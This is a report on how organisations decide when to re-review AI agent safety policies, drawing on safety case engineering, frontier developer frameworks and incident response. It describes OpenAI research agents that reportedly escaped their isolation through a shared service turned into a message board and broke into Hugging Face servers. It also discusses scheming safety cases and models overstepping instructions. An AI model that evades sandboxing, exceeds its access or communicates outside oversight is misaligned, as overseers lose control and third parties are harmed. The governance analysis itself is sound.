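# Event-triggered and scheduled review of AI agent safety policies

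## What an agent deployment policy is and how it goes out of date

An organisation can review the rules it has set for an AI agent when something happens, such as an accident or a new model from a supplier (event-triggered review), or on a date fixed in advance (scheduled review). It can also use both. The choice matters for AI agents because the facts an agent's rules are based on can change within weeks, often through another company's decisions.

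### The agent and its policy

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and completes it through a series of actions, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number during the task. The paper's example is a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a response, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. The agent may take different steps on the next ticket, so nobody can approve it by reviewing its steps in advance.

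*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test for the 30 products it surveyed. An agent had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in other systems and cope with loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. A system that only handles refunds would probably fail because its range of tasks is too narrow, but it can move money, which is reason enough to write rules for it.

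How much harm an agent can do depends on two properties, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls action-space and autonomy in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. An organisation can change either one alone, for example by adding a tool, which widens the action-space, or by removing an approval step, which increases autonomy.

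An agent deployment policy is an organisation's record of what an agent may do, which safeguards apply, who is responsible for it, and why the organisation judges this safe enough. Published checklists give a fair idea of the contents. Under *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, a newcomer should be able to learn from the documentation what the agent does, for whom, and which uses are prohibited. Actions with real-world effects should require a person's approval or have some other limit on the damage a mistake can do. The agent's credentials and data access should be limited to what the current task requires, a principle engineers call least privilege. IMDA adds a judgement about whether the risk remaining after all the safeguards is tolerable.

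Suppose a hypothetical retailer has an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a week. The agent reads the customer's message and record, then approves a refund of up to $100 or passes the case to a clerk. It runs on a supplier's model. A named owner runs the agent day to day and keeps its policy accurate, and a named approver decides whether it may run.

| Part of the policy | The refund agent's entry |
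|---|---|
| What it may do | Read customer records; approve refunds up to $100; pass everything else to a clerk |
| Safeguards | The payment system rejects any refund above $100; a clerk checks 50 decisions a week |
| Who answers for it | Owner: the head of customer service. Approver: the finance director |
| Why this is safe enough | No single mistake can cost more than $100; in tests before launch the agent caught most false claims; the weekly check would show up a run of bad decisions |

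The payment system enforces the $100 limit because a written instruction to the model is a weak safeguard. IMDA recommends limits that the agent cannot exceed, rather than limits that depend on the model following its prompt.

The bottom row is where a policy goes out of date. Its entries are claims about the world, and the world can change while the document stays as it was. Many organisations will be tempted to leave the row out, since the agent runs just as well without it, but then a later reviewer has nothing to check. (Safety engineers have a formal method for setting out such reasons, the safety case.)

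### The policy and the developer's framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, which is different from the agent deployment policy that the retailer needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (at helping someone make a biological weapon, say) that call for stronger protection once a model reaches them. OpenAI's model Astra reached one in 2026. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework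 therefore requires stronger safeguards for it.

These documents deal with much larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, concerns severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the refund agent wrongly approved every request at the full $100, it would lose $200,000 a week, and the losses would take about 96 years to reach $1 billion. The supplier could therefore follow its own framework fully while the retailer's agent wrongly approved refunds.

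Staufer and colleagues point out that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. In their case study of HubSpot, a business software company whose customers build their own agents, HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customers cannot inspect the model. The retailer, like those customers, cannot inspect the model, but only it knows why it chose $100.

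Documents about particular agents are also scarcer than company-wide ones, at least in public. Fifteen of the 30 products in the index referred to a company-wide safety framework or standard, while four had a system card (a developer's published account of tests and safeguards) for the agent itself. The survey used public information and correspondence with developers, so it would miss an internal policy like the retailer's. The count therefore reflects what outsiders can check and is only weak evidence of what deployers keep internally.

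For each model under its framework, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. The retailer could still copy this practice.

### Four ways for the reasons to fail

Suppose a customer wants a $300 refund for a coat, and the agent issues three $100 refunds, each of which the payment system allows. This incident disproves the claim that no single mistake can cost more than $100.

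Before the holidays, the retailer raises the agent's limit to $250 to shorten the queue. This is a scope change, meaning a change in an agent's tasks, users, permissions, tools or autonomy. Somebody will update the number in the policy, but perhaps nobody will revisit the argument based on the old number, even though the most the agent could pay out in a week has risen from $200,000 to $500,000.

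Then the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. This is an upstream update, a change that a supplier makes to a model, tool or data source the agent depends on. The update may make the agent better or worse, but either way the tests before launch were run on the older model.

Finally, the head of customer service leaves. That person had arranged for a clerk to check 50 decisions each week, but the successor has never heard of the check, and the clerk moves to other work. One of the safeguards is now gone, even though the agent, the model and the limit haven't changed.

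Some changes happen too gradually to have a date. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for teams that run agents, describes how a business process can change until the agent's abilities no longer fit it, and how the mismatch builds up unnoticed if nobody checks periodically. The retailer's customers, for example, might gradually learn which stories get a refund. No single day's change would look like an event that calls for a review, which is the main argument for scheduling regular reviews as well.

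### Re-reviews, triggers and dates

A re-review examines whether an approved policy still holds and ends in a decision to keep, change or suspend it. A trigger is an event, defined in advance, that requires a re-review. Defining triggers in advance matters most for small events, because a busy policy owner can always find a reason to wait, whereas everyone agrees that a review is needed after a serious enough accident.

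In the May 2026 version of its guidance, IMDA added advice that organisations define triggers for a change review. Its examples fall into four groups: technical (model updates, tool modifications), environmental (a shift in the business context), performance (anomalous or degraded behaviour) and regulatory. They do not include the departure of the person responsible.

A scheduled review is a re-review at a fixed interval, regardless of what has happened since the last one. A backstop date is the latest date for the next re-review if no trigger fires before it. The two differ once a trigger has fired. Suppose the finance director approves the refund policy on 1 March with a twelve-month interval, and the $300 coat triggers a re-review on the following 10 January. Under a scheduled review, the retailer reviews the policy again on 1 March, seven weeks later. With a backstop date, the twelve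 months restart on 10 January, so the next re-review is due by 10 January of the year after.

Stale time is the time between a change that invalidates a policy and the re-review that deals with it. Suppose the supplier's new model misses many more false claims than the old one and arrives one week after an annual review. If the change triggers no early review, the stale time is 51 weeks, and the agent handles 102,000 requests under a policy whose reasoning no longer holds. If the supplier's notice triggers a re-review and the retailer takes two weeks to complete it, the agent handles 4,000 such requests. Most of the requests will be honest in both cases, so stale time measures exposure but does not directly measure loss.

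### Why monitoring does not replace re-review

Deployers also monitor their agents continuously, using logs, alerts and spot checks to compare the agents' behaviour with the rules. A re-review is for checking whether the rules themselves are still right, so IMDA treats monitoring and change review under separate headings.

One of IMDA's case studies shows the gap between them. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored every type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human oversight was realistic. The agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. The audit can find a ticket that the agent handled badly, but reading individual tickets is a poor way to judge whether password resets belong in the lowest tier. At the high-risk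 end, the agent may not touch production deployments or security changes, though Dayos says it will reassess some of these as safeguards improve.

Once the retailer's refund limit has gone up to $250, a wrongly approved refund of $240 is within the rules, and an alert for refunds over the limit doesn't go off. Monitoring still has a part in re-review, because unusual behaviour can trigger one. It works well for catching problems like the three payments on one coat, but is nearly useless when somebody has raised a limit on purpose.

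### The two errors

Any rule about when to review a policy can leave the policy in force after its reasoning has failed, or trigger reviews that find nothing and use up attention. AWS warns of both problems. Its list of bad practices includes both letting agents operate on outdated business rules and making change processes so heavyweight that teams bypass them for urgent changes, which creates an informal process without governance or records.

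The shadow process is a reason to doubt that more review is always safer. Suppose each re-review takes the owner and the approver half a day each. An annual review then takes one working day in total. If every change to the agent's instructions triggers a review and the team changes them weekly, reviews take 52 working days a year, and within a few months the finance director is probably signing without reading. The retailer then has the paperwork of frequent review but still has a stale policy. IMDA describes a similar problem with approvals of single actions, where constant requests lead to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of over-trusting a system that has performed well so far.

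Grading changes helps match each one to the right level of review. IMDA suggests a light process for small prompt edits, a full governance review for model updates or changes in autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. AWS sorts changes by technical scope and business impact. However, someone still has to classify each change, and mistakes lead to the wrong level of review.

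A wasted review is also easier to notice than a stale policy. The two people who spend an afternoon on the review remember it, whereas a stale policy does no visible harm until someone discovers a loss. An organisation that adjusts its rule in response to complaints will therefore probably tend to review too rarely.

### How fast the ground moves

Annual reviews may be too infrequent for the pace at which models and tools changed in 2026. OpenAI published its assessment of Astra on 1 September, and its *Safety* news page lists the introduction of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, nine weeks later, on 5 November. A supplier that kept up that pace would release about five models between annual reviews. However, two announcements are too few to establish a rate, and a new model matters to the retailer only if the supplier moves the refund agent onto it.

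Agents also gain abilities after deployment. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave its developers two coding agents in October 2025 and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It added a third agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. By June, according to IMDA's case study, it was starting a second phase that would open approved outside tools to its own developers first and give developers in other government bodies access to the agents. GovTech planned these steps and built new controls before taking them. A policy written for the first phase and never updated would have been wrong about both the tools and the users within eight months.

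## Recording the assumptions that a trigger watches

A reviewer could tell that GovTech's first-phase rules no longer fitted its second phase only if GovTech had recorded which tools and users they were written for. Every trigger depends on such a record, because the person who notices a change is often not the person who wrote the policy. According to the refund agent's policy, the agent caught most false claims in tests before launch, but the policy doesn't name the model the retailer tested. An employee who reads the supplier's notice about a new model will therefore find nothing in the policy to connect it to. "Most" is also so vague that hardly any later result could contradict it.

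Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of safety case maintenance. Much of their work also applies to AI agents, although they have published far more methods than tests of those methods.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that design rules did not lead companies to assess the overall safety of their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

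The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. Suppose the retailer will tolerate up to $5,000 a week in wrongly approved refunds. The argument is a set of claims that together imply the objective. Here the claims are that the agent handles about 2,000 requests a week, that it wrongly approves at most 2% of them, and that no mistake costs more than $100. Multiplying these numbers gives a loss of at most $4,000 a week, which is $1,000 below the limit. The evidence is whatever supports each claim, such as the request log, the test results and the payment system's settings. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including the model version and the agent's instructions.

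The scope of a safety case can also contain a trigger. In a sample safety case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

### Tracing a change to the claims that rest on it

In the 1990s, engineers at Rolls-Royce had trouble keeping their safety cases up to date. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes the problems, drawing on discussions with the engineers and on the published literature. Some changes looked harmless but were not, and others had knock-on effects that were hard to find in long documents. The assumptions behind a claim were often missing altogether.

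Their remedy relies on the Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. Claims sit above the evidence that supports them, and context (assumptions, operating limits, definitions) hangs off to the side. The links between the items show what depends on what. Maintenance then takes five steps:

1. **Recognise the challenge.** Someone notices that a requirement, a piece of evidence or an assumption no longer matches the world.
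2. **Find it on the diagram.** The engineer puts a cross on the item that the change affects.
3. **Follow the links.** A cross on a piece of evidence casts doubt on the claims above it. A cross on an assumption casts doubt on the claim it is attached to and on everything beneath that claim, because lower claims inherit the assumption.
4. **Choose a repair.** The engineer can weaken the requirement, narrow the context, find more evidence or change the system.
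5. **Rebuild the argument.** The engineer works down from the highest damaged claim until each claim again has evidence under it. If the repair damages something else, the process starts again.

Kelly and McDermid work through the example of a nuclear reactor's control system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4. Engineers then learn that the analysis tool had a flaw. They mark the analysis results with a cross, and then the 2.7-second claim that depends on them. This also puts the 5-second claim in question, but the tests still support it by a wide margin. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone repairing it or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think the rerun is probably best. If it gave 2.9 seconds, the engineers would revise the 2.7-second claim,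 and the 5-second claim would stand.

The reactor's argument still holds because it has a safety margin and two independent kinds of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend designing both into an argument from the start.

The same steps work on the refund agent. When the supplier replaces the model, the retailer puts a cross on the launch tests, then the 2% claim, then the $5,000 objective. The $100 claim gets no cross, because the payment system enforces that limit whichever model is running. The retailer has to rerun its tests but can leave the payment system alone, which is much less work than re-examining the whole policy.

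Kelly and McDermid built the third step into a software tool, the Safety Argument Manager. The tool flags every claim that a change might affect, and the engineer decides which flags to ignore. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason whenever the engineer decides that a claim is not affected, because a mistake there hides any effects further along the chain.

The tool does not help with the first step, which is noticing that an assumption has failed. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes that drivers act on the buzzer, but if it sounds too often they may learn to cancel it by reflex. The safety argument then fails even though the equipment has not changed, and somebody has to notice the drivers' behaviour before any software can trace the consequences. A clerk who has just checked 49 correct refunds in a row may similarly approve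 the next one by reflex.

Kelly and McDermid illustrate tracing with a worked example and report that, in their experience, anything beyond a trivial case needs a tool. More than two decades later, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed the methods researchers had proposed. They found that industry still did the work by hand, that the methods flagged more items than a change affected, and that few of the methods quantified the impact. The over-flagging is the most worrying of these findings for a small organisation, because false alarms take up as much attention as real ones.

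### Version numbers and numerical limits

In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) set out to automate the narrower task of finding out-of-date evidence. Each piece of evidence carries a list of its inputs and their version numbers. A program flags the evidence if any of those inputs has since moved to a later version. Software developers already use the same idea to decide which parts of a program to rebuild.

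Their example is a system that monitors the fuel level in heavy vehicles, where running out of fuel can cut power to the steering and brakes. An engineer simplifies the software by moving one component's tasks into another. The program finds that an earlier check for software lock-ups used the previous design and marks that check as suspect. An engineer must still judge whether the old result holds. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the program's checks or studied how useful they were.

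The idea is untested, but the retailer could copy it with little work. It would list the model version, the agent's instructions, the tools and the test cases beside its launch results, and a short script could compare the list with the live system every morning. The script would catch only changes that come with a new version number, so it would miss a supplier's unannounced change to a model or the departure of the head of customer service.

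A version check also treats all changes alike, however small. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat instead calculate how much each component's failure probability can rise before the whole system misses its target. They do this with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and attach each limit to the matching claim. An engineer just updates the number if a rise is within the limit, but the claim needs review if the rise is larger. The paper's example is a hypothetical aircraft braking system.

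The refund agent's expected loss can grow by 25%, from $4,000 to $5,000, before it exceeds what the retailer will tolerate. Requests can therefore rise to 2,500, the error rate to 2.5%, or the limit to $125, if the other two stay the same. The retailer's holiday limit of $250 would raise the expected loss to $10,000, twice what it will tolerate.

Jaradat and colleagues set each limit by assuming that only one component gets worse at a time. That may well be false for the retailer. If requests and the error rate each rise by 15%, both stay within their limits, but the weekly loss reaches about $5,290. The retailer therefore needs to watch the weekly loss as well as each component.

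### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in a safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires manufacturers to use such indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines why these indicators should work and how they might fail.

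Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. Under the standard, a manufacturer may not rely on lagging indicators alone. For the refund agent, money lost to false claims is a lagging indicator. The number of times the payment system blocks a refund above $100 is a leading indicator, because each block means the agent tried to do something it shouldn't.

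A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise in errors. The clerk checks 50 decisions a week, so at a 2% error rate the clerk should find one wrong approval in a typical week. If the threshold for a re-review is four wrong approvals in a week, chance alone will set off the trigger in about 1.8% of weeks while the true rate is still 2%, or roughly once a year. If the rate has risen to 6%, the trigger fires in about 35% of weeks, so the retailer would wait nearly three weeks on average to find out. The weekly sample is too small to reliably distinguish 2% from 2.5%, the rate at which the safety margin runs out, so the retailer would have to check far more decisions to watch the margin itself.

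UL 4600 treats a breach as showing that the claim is false. With a sample this small, a breach shows only that the claim may be false, which is still a good reason to investigate. It is more dangerous to infer that a claim is true because its indicator stays within bounds. As Ratiu and colleagues point out, the claim can still fail, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator.

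They propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One fires when a system-level loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. The $300 coat is an example, because the payment system blocked none of the three refunds. The right response is to repair the set of indicators as well as recover the money.

Ratiu and colleagues list eleven ways the reasoning behind indicators could fail, including a warning that comes too late to act on. The paper, which they describe as initial work, analyses the standard's logic and does not report results from vehicles on the road.

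### Dynamic safety cases for AI

A dynamic safety case takes in measurements continuously, and software helps to revise it as they change. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why AI might need one. Engineers build a conventional system to a specification, so its safety case stays largely the same until the next design change or certification. AI developers train a model and then discover what it can do, and they often have no agreed right answer to test it against. If a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may also change it without notice.

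Lee and colleagues build on earlier proposals for dynamic safety case management systems and for safety arguments that software can check. They link a safety case's claims to live measurements and describe three pieces of software: a builder that updates the case after each round of testing, a validator that lets a regulator or outside auditor check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions. They apply this approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. One worked case can show that the method fits a real system, but not what share of harmful changes it would catch.

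Other research suggests that the full system is still far from being built. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of work on validating AI agents, found that most monitoring papers describe local safeguards. It found no complete chain linking requirements to live evidence and then to documents an auditor could use.

Frontier developers have adopted parts of the idea for their models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company records what could undo its reasons for accepting a risk. For models under the EU AI Act, it will also reassess the risk and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. These triggers are sensible, but "materially" leaves a lot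 to the judgment of whoever applies them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level, meaning one at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. After release, safety cases "may be updated" in light of monitoring and incidents, which permits updates but does not require them. Material updates go to an internal governance body. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was firmer, stating that the company would "continue to review and update the safeguards and safety case after deployment". The difference may mean little, because the 2025 text was a blog post, where loose phrasing is common.

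Google has a more definite rule for new versions of a model. It repeats its full capability assessment if a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. A developer can apply such a rule only if someone has recorded those reasons.

OpenAI has also proposed extending safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

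### Five assumptions for the refund agent

The retailer can get much of the benefit from a one-page table. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends that each monitored condition have a stated assumption, a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a person or body with authority to resolve it. The table below adapts that list.

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Watcher | Required review |
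|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never refunds more than $100 on one order | Daily refund total for each order | Any total above $100, or any change to the limit | Payments team | Full re-review; after a breach, clerks handle all refunds until it ends |
| The agent wrongly approves at most 2% of requests | Weekly check of 50 decisions | Four or more wrong approvals | Internal auditor | Rerun the launch tests within a week and reassess the claim |
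| The agent uses the model, instructions and tools that the retailer tested | Daily comparison of version numbers | Any difference | IT department | Rerun the tests before the new version goes live, or within two days if it already has |
| The agent handles about 2,000 requests a week | Weekly count | More than 2,500 | Finance analyst | Recalculate the expected loss within a week and reconsider the limit |
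| The owner knows the safeguards and keeps them running | Log of completed checks; staff changes | Fewer than 50 checks in a week, or a new owner | Personnel department | Go through every safeguard with the owner within a week |

The top row replaces the old claim that no single mistake can cost more than $100, which the coat case showed was false. The new claim is better but imperfect, since a customer with four orders could still collect $400. Any change to the limit requires a full re-review here because the whole argument depends on that number, though the retailer could sort smaller changes by size.

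Neither the head of customer service nor the refund agent is a watcher. The head of customer service wants a short queue and would be tempted to explain away a bad week. If the agent wrongly believes a customer's story, it will also record that refund as correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that monitoring for drift run independently of an agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

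Monitors can also fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or a service that has stopped running, so the last row counts missing checks as a breach. After the head of customer service left, nobody was doing the weekly check, so no problems were reported. Under this table, the personnel department would have asked about the missing check within a week or so.

### The objection that safety cases invite false confidence

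A tidy table can make a policy look safer than it is. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but people who have spent years on a method may not be its best judges. AI researchers who answered questions for the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* were divided over whether safety cases would have a strong positive influence.

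For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people who worked with safety cases in fields including cars, railways, aviation and medical devices. Some worried about bias, because a manufacturer that writes its own case can leave out whatever doesn't suit it. In a follow-up survey, the participants ranked managing change second in importance among seven challenges, after finding one's way around a large case. The sample was small, with nine participants from 45 invitations, but their concern about managing change fits the finding of Cârlan and colleagues that the work was still manual.

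The usual reply is to have outsiders attack the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this on a public document from Google DeepMind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The company had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was unsafe.

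They found that the company's stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such abilities in real use. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

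A careful developer published a case with serious gaps, as the critics would predict, but the reviewers could find those gaps because the developer had set out its argument step by step. They could not have done so with a bare assurance of safety. One review of one case can't establish that outside scrutiny prevents harm, and four person-months is far too much work for an agent whose expected losses are $4,000 a week. The retailer could instead ask a colleague from another department to spend an afternoon trying to get the agent to approve a bad refund.

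### The objection that nobody can watch an unstated assumption

A trigger can detect a change only in an assumption that somebody has written down, and the most dangerous assumptions may be those that seemed too obvious to mention. Barrett and colleagues found several unstated assumptions. The DeepMind document did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory that might be connected to it. It also covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If the company had moved from one to the other, no stated condition would have changed, so no trigger would have fired.

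They also noticed a problem specific to AI developers. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which the company was trying to give its models because they make products more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and recommended that reviewers ask how long a case is meant to remain valid.

Writing the argument down reveals some hidden assumptions. A safety specialist with 25 years' experience described the effect to Cheng and colleagues: "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" An organisation can also add a row to its table whenever something goes wrong without a warning, as the retailer did after the coat, but that only helps after the first loss.

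Both remedies could miss the refund agent's customers gradually learning which stories get a refund. The table has no row for this, and a story that fools the agent might also fool the clerk who does the weekly check. Someone would have to compare approved refunds with the goods customers actually sent back. No trigger in the table calls for this comparison, so it is left to a scheduled review.

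## Incidents and near misses as triggers

The $300 coat incident is an easy trigger to use, and most organisations that review policies in response to events will probably start with incidents like it. But staff can handle an incident competently without anyone asking whether the policy was wrong.

### From detection to cause

OpenAI describes a typical incident response in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Automated monitoring, an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press first flags a possible incident. Staff decide whether it counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and tell the right teams. They limit the damage, look for the root cause and then work on a lasting fix. *Deployment corrections* (2023) had already proposed similar contingency plans for cases where pre-release checks fail to stop a dangerous frontier model.

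At the retailer, the payments team notices three payments on one order. The team rates the incident minor because only $300 is at stake, and has clerks handle refunds for the afternoon. An engineer finds that the payment system checks each payment but never adds up the payments on an order. The engineer fixes this, and the agent is handling refunds again by evening.

A severity rating based on losses is a poor guide to whether the policy needs a review. The coat incident cost at most $300, but it disproved one of the policy's main claims. A week in which the agent wrongly approves $4,000 of refunds costs more, yet is something the policy already allows for. The retailer should therefore record both how much harm each incident did and which written assumption, if any, it contradicted.

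### How a repair can close an incident

After the engineer corrects the payment system, the finance director still has questions to answer, such as why the launch tests included no customer who wanted more than $100, and whether the retailer can keep relying on those tests. But the incident looks finished, the engineer has no reason to raise these questions, and the head of customer service wants the queue to move.

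The forum post *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* describes this pattern at a developer. (V&V is verification and validation, or checking that a system meets its requirements.) OpenAI had explained why a model overstepped its instructions during long tasks, and one of its fixes was to train the model to remember instructions better. The post objects that the explanation never goes back to the requirement the model had broken. Its author later found that OpenAI did link its written rules for model behaviour to tests, which was better practice than he or she had assumed. But the model broke two rules, and OpenAI tested one only in its easy form and the other not at all. Better training might repair that model, but a later model with the same fault could still pass the tests.

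Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" after an investigation, so the step where someone might ask such questions is optional. That wording is reasonable for a company with many small incidents, but it leaves the decision to people who have just finished a repair and want to move on. The retailer could instead add a field to its incident form for the policy claim that the event contradicted. Anyone who entered "none" would have to give a reason, much as Kelly and McDermid wanted engineers to record why a change left a claim intact.

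### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how many warnings can pass before a review starts. In May and June, the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in these runs were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal software service, which they turned into a message board.

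In July, agents being tested on their hacking ability used this access to look for answers outside the company. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

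The table lists the signals that could have prompted a re-review before 18 August, when OpenAI announced it would change its safety framework.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage remain unaware of the board | About 84 |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which responders trace to the board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | 52 |
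| 5 July | The agents' activity has brought down the shared service | Staff remove exposed credentials, rebuild the service and resume evaluations | 44 |
| 19 July | A second security alert | Staff begin stopping the tests and investigate | 30 |
| 7 August | Tests suggest that a new model may have critical hacking ability | OpenAI pauses work on the model that lacks stricter controls | 11 |

On 5 July, for example, staff treated the incident as closed once they had made a repair. They addressed the outage and one known route into the service, but not the assumption that the agents were isolated, even though other staff had already seen evidence against it. By 8 July the agents were back online with a new message board.

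On 27 June the on-call staff answered the narrower question of whether to stop the evaluation. Someone can reasonably decide not to stop an evaluation and still report that a safeguard has failed, but only if there is a person to report it to.

### The gap in monitoring

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on what it considered its riskiest work, mainly staff use of coding agents and many of its frontier training runs, but not on the July evaluations. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

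OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve them. OpenAI had run the evaluations without the safeguards it gives customers, to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

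Both gaps came from decisions about where safeguards should apply. No repair to the shared service could have closed them, so the company had to re-examine its policy.

### What OpenAI changed

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's frontier safety framework and is separate from its Frontier Governance Framework. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical-level hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

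The announcement of 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives both events as reasons for changing the framework. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the incident would have been enough by itself. (That same month OpenAI was disputing a report, covered in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, that it had disbanded the team behind the framework in July.)

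After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

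OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, rated Critical under the existing framework, which it had promised to change 16 days earlier. A re-review can properly lead to this kind of result, with stronger safeguards now and new wording later, but the new wording needs a deadline, and the August announcement did not give one.

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output from frontier research models also stops if that system fails.

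This settled monitoring coverage and added a checkpoint at each stage. But the document describes current practice, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

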